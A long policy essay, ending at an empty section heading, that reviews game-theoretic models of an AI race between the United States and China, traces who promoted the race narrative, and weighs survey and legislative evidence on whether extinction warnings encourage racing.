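The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* implies that a longer lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when states will use a technology before they have learned to make it safe, and find that a longer lead can be more dangerous. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it may risk using an unsafe version. Catching up then reduces the shared danger, because the laggard can compete without taking such a large risk.

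So a country that is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that has drawn level or fallen hopelessly far back. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months, but nobody knows how to translate that gap into the race model's terms. A lag a few months longer might put China out of contention or leave it just close enough to gamble.

The model by Roussel and colleagues can produce a similar situation, which they call "Subversion". Suppose a winner-takes-all race is otherwise identical, but the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both sides took the same precautions. The leader will pause, even if the laggard keeps racing, once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.35 times the value of a safe win. But the laggard will keep racing against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. Between those values, the leader's pause gives the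 laggard a better chance of winning. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and spend it on a pause, because the rival could take its biggest risks during the pause.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is a bad idea even on the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. But if AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, so the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved in a sudden leap, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a nuclear-armed rival could attack pre-emptively and that a few people could use the technology to seize power at home.

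If racing is this dangerous, Katzke and Futerman argue, states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They therefore think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. In the illustration at the start of this section, the threshold was one in three, and when the payoff for racing alone rose to 15, no amount of trust was enough to justify holding back. People who favour racing would dispute the payoff of 2, since they expect a lone winner to do very well.

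Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that cares only about its own survival could knowingly endanger humanity. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that they will lose control of superintelligence if they build it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. They will build it, because that seems less risky. They would stop if a warning raised their estimate of losing control to 25%, or if an inspection scheme cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%. But if the warning also convinced them that China was sure to build superintelligence, they would have an even stronger reason to build it first.

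Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on military AI in general would probably fail. Inspectors would struggle to tell military uses from civilian ones, and looking closely enough to be sure could expose other secrets. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because they expect superintelligence to need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that states could keep separate from ordinary military computing. Their argument is weaker if companies pursue superintelligence by training better versions of the products they sell, since an outsider can't easily tell when work on a commercial model becomes a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would also be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

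*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a more recent RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which China and the United States sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring both more economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Adding existential risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation, so in this model too, the prize and the danger have opposite effects on the rivalry.

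### What the models leave out

These models take the payoffs as given and don't include extinction warnings, so readers have to guess how officials would change those payoffs after hearing one. Nor has anyone measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. The models can help identify which changes would make a race more dangerous, but the percentages they produce aren't forecasts.

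Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, but a warning might convince only one government. In the illustration with a prize of 10, suppose that A believes in the disaster and B doesn't. B then races whatever A does. A expects this and races too, because racing gives it −5 and holding back gives it −6. If A expected to lose 50 in the disaster, it would hold back and B would race alone. Frightening one side more might therefore leave only the other racing, which is safer than both racing but is what opponents of a unilateral pause fear.

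The models also treat each country as a single actor with steady aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces elections every four years, which can make short-term gains more attractive than the country's long-term interest. A company that profits from the race might persuade a government that the prize is larger, or the rival more determined, than it is.

Most of the models assume both sides are already competing to build the technology. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, believing otherwise could do a lot of damage. In the table with a disaster, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will start to race, which gives the rival a good reason to race too.

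## Who built the story of a race with China?

A mistaken belief about a rival can start a race, so it matters where Washington got its beliefs about China. Since 2017, defence contractors, social media companies, AI laboratories, think tanks and officials have all described AI as a contest with China that America must win. They had different aims, and the early versions of the story had little to do with human extinction.

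Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace this history in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper. Liu drew on it for the article in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The four follow what technology companies said about China and which policies the companies wanted, and they find that the same story supported the case for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. This history can show who promoted the story and who stood to gain, but not what Washington would have done if the companies had kept quiet.

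The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, which also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Liu lists both organisations among the apparent influences on President Biden's AI policy, so she is criticising the influence of Transformer's funder. The funding could still have made the article harsher on companies that dismiss the risk of catastrophe.

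### The first pitches

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank soon put their names to a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest over AI to the space race.

In private, Altman reportedly made a bolder claim. From 2017, he repeatedly warned officials at American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions in public money to match it, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence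 agencies found no evidence of the programme. Both accounts rest on the *New Yorker*'s reporting, so they don't corroborate each other.

Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. If the report is right, he also made the pitch. But the pitch relied on a supposed Chinese project, and an official who had never heard of extinction risk could have found it just as alarming.

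In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company now called Meta, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Trying to avoid regulation, he warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting American work on facial recognition could leave the United States behind. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. The AI Now Institute finds that the tech industry made similar arguments against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill.

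Military suppliers wanted the government to spend more. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI got a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir has defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer.

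The companies profited from the spending they recommended, but officials may not have needed persuading. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper was already warning about China's ambitions and urging technology firms to work with the military. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews academic and policy writing on the subject and attributes the narrative largely to officials and policy commentators who treated AI as a security threat.

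Industry and government are also hard to separate. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a public body with many members from industry. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial AI suppliers and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. One of its members later worked on the 2022 chip controls.

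### From ordinary AI to AGI

Most of these early arguments concerned ordinary commercial and military AI. Transformer reports that senior Biden administration officials grew more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three ideas spread among policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would have lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise says winner-takes-all thinking has taken over most of Washington's think tanks.

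In August 2024, Werner observed in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that the laboratories had also changed their message over the previous two years, from promising to benefit all of humanity to describing a zero-sum contest between nations. Altman, for example, wrote in the *Washington Post* that if China took the lead, it would force foreign companies to hand over user data. In the same article, he asked for public-private partnerships to build the infrastructure that AI companies need.

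Some legislators adopted the industry's language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses connected unfettered AI development with American values and that several senators then made the same connection. The senators may already have held this view, though.

### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

Congress created the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The commission sent its annual report to congressional leaders on 19 November 2024, according to the report's *2024 Executive Summary*. MeriTalk reports that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to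 get multi-year contracts and the Pentagon to give the project priority.

One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". But the 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends that America build it, and offers no evidence that China is racing to do so. Helberg was then an adviser to Karp at Palantir. He had also co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which has brought technology investors and legislators together since 2023 to counter Chinese influence on the American technology industry.

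The commission accepted that AGI would be enormously powerful, but its recommendations did not discuss AI safety, alignment or the possibility that nobody could control AGI. This is very close to what critics of existential-risk rhetoric fear, though it is unclear whether any warning influenced the commission. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea to a wider public in June 2024. Aschenbrenner did warn of catastrophe. The commission reported five months later, but that doesn't prove it got the idea from him, and even if it did, it could have been persuaded by what he said the US stood to gain and not by his warning.

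### Advertisements and elections

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

OpenAI submitted its own advice to the administration for the AI Action Plan, a national strategy that the White House published that July. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, expand government use of AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

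Both parties spoke of AI as a contest with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The companies also took the argument to voters. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race in 2025. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million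 to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority. Meta set up two super PACs of its own.

By 2026 the story was also a reply to people who wanted AI to slow down. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that industry allies attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on existential risk with two Chinese scientists. Some also suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to data centres. Experts told Semafor that this was far-fetched and that Chinese state media was probably just exploiting an existing American argument. Zuckerberg was still making his case in August 2026, when he called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

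### Three groups of speakers

People who blame "doomers" for the race often mean only some of those who fear catastrophe. Sorting speakers by whether they fear catastrophe and whether they want America to race makes it clearer who built the story.

| Group | Examples | What they argued for | Access to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear catastrophe, want to lead | Amodei, Aschenbrenner, Altman in 2023 | Build quickly, keep advanced chips from China, use the lead to make AI safe | Greatest under Biden |
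| Dismiss catastrophe, want to lead | Andreessen, David Sacks | Regulate lightly, spread American technology around the world | Greatest under Trump, from January 2025 |
| Fear catastrophe, oppose racing | Hinton, Bengio, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Slow down, cooperate with China, limit superintelligence | Mostly from outside, through open letters and panels |

The first group made the most dramatic claims about what was at stake in the race. Amodei's 2024 plan for an "entente" of allied democracies would offer authoritarian states a share of AI's economic benefits if they became democratic. If they refused, they would face a military with better AI. Aschenbrenner wanted a trillion-dollar programme to build computing and energy infrastructure. Soon after publishing his essay, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

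This group's ideas reached the Biden administration through RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a think tank associated with Schmidt. Open Philanthropy also helped fund a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The critics have a reasonable case here, since some people who feared advanced AI helped persuade officials that America had to get it first.

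Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, belongs to the second group. In a 2023 essay he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error" and wrote that the greatest risk was that China would win "global dominance" and the West would not. David Sacks became the White House's AI czar in 2025 and defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm who became a White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction". Michael Kratsios, who had worked at Scale AI, became the president's science adviser, and Helberg went to the State Department.

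These officials wanted to race even though the best-known among them rejected the premise that AGI was near, so a warning about superintelligence is very unlikely to have convinced them. The idea of a race was circulating among contractors and technology companies well before the Biden administration, though the officials may have inherited it from that administration.

Worry about a rival can also lead people to the third group's conclusion. Werner thinks AI is too powerful for a rival to have the advantage, and argues that winner-takes-all talk could provoke China into racing or attacking Taiwan. Such talk might also weaken potential allies in Beijing. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety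 guardrails.

Some speakers are hard to place in any one of the three groups. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, but by 2025 he was asking for much the same things as the second group, and he gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Wang paid for the "AI War" advertisement, but two months later he co-wrote a paper with Schmidt and Hendrycks that warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The AI Now Institute also opposes racing, but it is sceptical about AGI, so it fits none of the groups.

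### Can an interested party be right?

Some promoters of the race believe in it. Werner suspects that investors and companies selling military services are mostly thinking about profit, but finds a deep conviction in the early writings of Amodei and Altman that AI is a winner-takes-all game. Liu also accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns. The Chinese government censors and closely monitors its citizens, so it is reasonable to worry about what it would do with much more powerful AI. It announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and Chinese models are not far behind American ones. But none of this shows that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, which its published plans barely mention.

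Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) suggests one reason Americans may find weak evidence of a Chinese threat persuasive. McInerney argues that talk of an AI race with China relies on the idea of a "Clash of Civilizations", in which China and the West are natural opposites, and revives old European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China. This makes cooperation look hopeless before anyone has tried it. The argument is a good reason to distrust claims about what "the Chinese" want, but criticism of a particular Chinese government policy can still be correct.

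A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, which may turn out to be true or false. Altman's reported story about a secret project did not hold up when officials looked into it, while Zuckerberg's claim that regulation could slow American companies might be true even though it suited him. Companies' interests can also conflict. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which wants to sell them chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Each company would profit from the policy it says would help America win, but at least one of them must be wrong about whether the controls help.

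## Does race talk change what voters and legislators want?

Technology companies and investors have paid for advertisements and election campaigns that warn voters about falling behind China, presumably because they expect the message to work. Researchers can test whether it does by showing such a message to some people and not others. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford, ran such an experiment in June 2018.

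Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm YouGov. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. The survey then assigned each person at random to one of four groups of about 500:

- The control group read nothing more.
- The "nationalism" group read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. The text quoted a leaked memo in which a White House security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
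- The "war risks" group read that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that this could cause a catastrophic accident, such as an automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's view that competition over AI was the "most likely cause of World War Three".
- The "common humanity" group read the same warning, but with a different ending. Stephen Hawking said that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization", and that good management could make it a force for good.

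Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | Agree: more military AI | Disagree: more military AI | Average score: more military AI | Agree: cooperate with China |
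|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% |

The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. Support was slightly lower than in the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. Only the war-risks message had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement with more military spending by 27%.

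### What the 27% measures

The share of people who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%. The 27% drop is in the average support score, which fell from about 0.61 to 0.45. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* lists the answers and scores "strongly agree" as 2, "somewhat agree" as 1, a neutral answer as 0, and the two kinds of disagreement as −1 and −2. People who answered "I don't know" get the average score of everyone else (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix A*).

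The 27% figure depends on where the scale starts. If the five answers were numbered from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3.61 to 3.45, or about 5%. On either scale, opinion moved roughly a sixth of the distance between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". Most of the change came from people moving into opposition, which rose by six percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe write in their report's summary that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description than 27%.

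The effect may also be due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if none of the messages had any effect, six independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. The war-risks and common-humanity texts were identical except for the closing quotation, yet only one moved opinion. Perhaps a world war is easier to picture than the worst event in the history of civilisation, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from chance.

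The experiment also provides limited evidence that the nationalist message has no effect. The control group had already read that an arms race with China was beginning, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding more race talk. In another 2018 survey, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution found that support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. Both results could be right if mentioning a rival raises support but further argument adds nothing. With 500 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a real shift of three or four percentage points.

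### Do warnings make people want to race?

None of the messages was an extinction warning like the one Hinton and Altman signed in 2023. The war-risks text was about two governments losing control of their weapons in a crisis, and did not mention an AI with its own goals. It also warned about racing itself, so it gave readers a direct reason to oppose an arms race, which a bare statement that AI could kill everyone does not.

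Hawking's remark is the closest to existential-risk rhetoric. If such talk made people want to race, the common-humanity group should have favored military AI more than the control group did, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. This is some evidence against the claim that warnings cause racing, at least among the public, although Hawking's message was mild by the standards of 2026 and came with a reassurance.

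In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. About a third of respondents expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it would be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction. People who feared it mostly didn't want anyone to build it; the correlation between expecting a good outcome and wanting the technology developed was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the question didn't mention China, and critics of the warnings worry about what people want once they believe that a rival will build it anyway.

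More recently, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a strong warning by surveying people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 96% agreed afterwards that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was then 70% if development continued unimpeded. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it.

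These figures are weak evidence about the general public, because the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers had written the book under discussion. They do suggest that a long, direct warning can change newcomers' beliefs about the danger. The questions covered the size and priority of the risk and people's confidence in their estimates, but not China. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could favour either a treaty or a faster American programme.

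Surveys on AI policy now include China. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked people in seven countries, including China and the United States, to choose between pairs of proposed rules for AI at work, in policing and in war. They varied the features of the rules at random to estimate how much each one mattered. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about different military uses of AI. For *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), Corvino and Li surveyed students at two leading universities in Beijing. All three show what people think, but none compares people who have heard race talk with people who haven't. A Chinese version of Zhang and Dafoe's experiment would be particularly informative, because a message that calms Americans could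 have a different effect in a country that most people regard as trying to catch up.

### What the polls find

More Americans think China leads in AI than think the United States does. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 36% of American adults thought China was ahead in developing AI, and 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were level, and a third weren't sure. By Epoch AI's index, though, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. A politician who tells voters that the country is losing the race may be repeating what many of them already think, which could partly explain why an extra message does so little.

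Pew also asked its 3,488 respondents how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of these, 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats. The gap by age was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over choosing one of those answers, compared with 26% of people under 30.

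RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) makes Americans look more hawkish. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was just as strong, with 72% at 6 or higher and 38% at 10. The RAND and Pew results don't show that Americans lost interest between the surveys, because a 6 out of 10 on RAND's scale might well be "somewhat important" on Pew's.

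RAND described the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win contest as "a resounding yes". But a respondent could give American leadership 10 out of 10 without having to sacrifice anything for it, and might give safety testing 10 out of 10 too.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. It infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China rather than from fears about AI in particular. If that is right, telling people more about how powerful AI is might raise the value they place on winning without making them more hostile to China. In the race models, that would mean a larger prize with no change in dislike of the rival. The finding is only a correlation, though, and people who already wanted America to lead might have read more about AI for that reason.

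### When the question includes a trade-off

Opponents of regulation argue that strict rules would give China the lead in AI. Between 3 and 7 April 2026, the American polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less enthusiastic than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it.

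A year earlier, the company had asked a similar question without naming China. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports that 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. In the same March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and to slow down Chinese AI.

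The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower AI development, found something similar in a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans that it shared with TIME. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. However, the wording favored the institute's position. It described the careful approach as a way of keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who worried mainly about China could also choose it.

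In another question from that poll, 50% said that America should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build such a system as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. Even the more cautious answer assumes that America is ahead and can impose rules on other countries, so it is weak evidence that respondents opposed American leadership in AI. And 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed.

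Other sponsors have got the answers they probably wanted. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members fear losing work to AI, commissioned a poll that found safeguards and copyright protection more popular than leading China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). But people can support all of these goals, so comparing their popularity doesn't show which they would give up. America's New Majority Project, which sorts respondents into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", reported that opinion on rapid AI development changed after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Asking people the same question again after raising a threat invites them to change their answer, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the change the threat itself caused.

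The same project found that 74% of Americans don't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. This distrust matters more for arms control than how much people care about winning, because voters can dislike a race and still reject a treaty they expect only one side to keep. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were less pessimistic in 2018, though their question was about whether cooperation was possible rather than about trust in the Party. On average, they saw a 48% chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI systems safe and aligned with human values.

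### What gets a legislator's attention

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI and invite them to a webinar. They randomly varied whether an email told a story, gave expert information or, as a control, only described the think tank (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). They also randomly varied whether the stories and expert information emphasized competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

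The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links, registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. The competition frame did no better than the ethics frame with state legislators in 2021, even if, as Samm Sacks said, a lobbyist can get anything done in Washington by attaching the word "China" to it. Schiff and Schiff note in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that this result held regardless of party.

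This result supports few further conclusions. A click shows interest but not necessarily agreement, since a legislator might open a story about China in order to argue with it. Some of the clicks probably came from staff. The 34% is an average over different stories, so it doesn't measure the effect of race talk. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, to people who control neither the military budget nor chip exports.

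*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of state legislators, in which 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The rest chose the view that the benefits were tremendous and the risks would not be too hard to address. The share who saw a major concern was similar among Republicans (70%) and Democrats (76%). But only 129 offices replied, about 2% of those invited, and legislators who volunteer for a survey on AI may be unusually worried about it.

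The parties differed more on what to do. Two thirds of the Democrats favoured formal regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among those worth listening to on AI policy. Companies have been among the main promoters of the race story, so it could reach legislators through them without changing what voters want.

Evidence on more senior officials is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about uses such as driverless cars and automated surgery. Few officials decide on military AI and chip exports, and they don't take part in online experiments. They also hear the same argument for years from colleagues, donors and intelligence briefings, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's respondents read a few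 paragraphs and answered at once. A message that voters forget within a week could still matter if it gives a minister a reason to do what he already wanted to do. Politicians may also avoid voting for regulation because they fear an advertisement accusing them of helping China, even if such advertisements change hardly any votes.

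## What have governments done when warnings met the race argument?

A survey shows what legislators think about AI, but their answers don't decide policy. Since 2024, American officials have also had to make policy decisions while some people warned that AI was dangerous and others replied that caution would hand the lead to China. A decision is good evidence that race talk changes policy if somebody invoked China, the decision went their way, and the other reasons for it would not have been enough on their own. The last condition is hard to meet because politicians usually have several reasons for what they do.

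### California's safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio, who had warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, both supported the bill.

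Andreessen Horowitz made the argument about China on its website. OpenAI made a milder version in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI because of its importance to American competitiveness and national security. The legislature passed the bill anyway in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Newsom's veto message doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor in that position has to worry about companies moving to other states, and he might well have vetoed the bill even if China had no AI industry.

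In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Companies and politicians were talking about the race at least as much in 2025 as in 2024, so if Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill because of the race, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too. The more obvious difference was that SB 53 didn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned from experts.

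### A new president

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and spy services.

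Trump had a simpler reason to revoke Biden's AI order than a belief that the race with China outweighed caution. Republicans had already promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform, complaining that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, most of which had nothing to do with China or AI.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a better example of the race argument's influence, since its full title begins *Winning the Race*. The administration told federal agencies to look for rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend money. But it also wanted government experts to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it backed research into how AI systems work and how to control them. People worried about catastrophe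 had been asking for such testing and research. These measures may have stayed in the plan because officials could describe them as national security. If so, the race argument affects which safety measures a government will accept, and governments will probably be least willing to accept those that can't be presented as a defence against foreigners, such as rules on biased hiring software.

### The fight over state laws

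In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without this moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Senators voted almost unanimously against the moratorium, although members of both parties had been telling witnesses that America had to beat China. Many Republican governors opposed it because it would take power from their states, and other opponents wanted to keep state laws protecting children or musicians. Senators could accept the race argument and still vote against the moratorium because other concerns mattered more to them.

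The argument had more success with the president. In December 2025, after Congress had declined to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order that described the country as in a race with its adversaries. It set up a team at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this was weaker than what the House had passed. Obeying one set of rules is also cheaper for companies than obeying fifty, so they had a reason to want the order that was unrelated to China.

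### The order of May 2026

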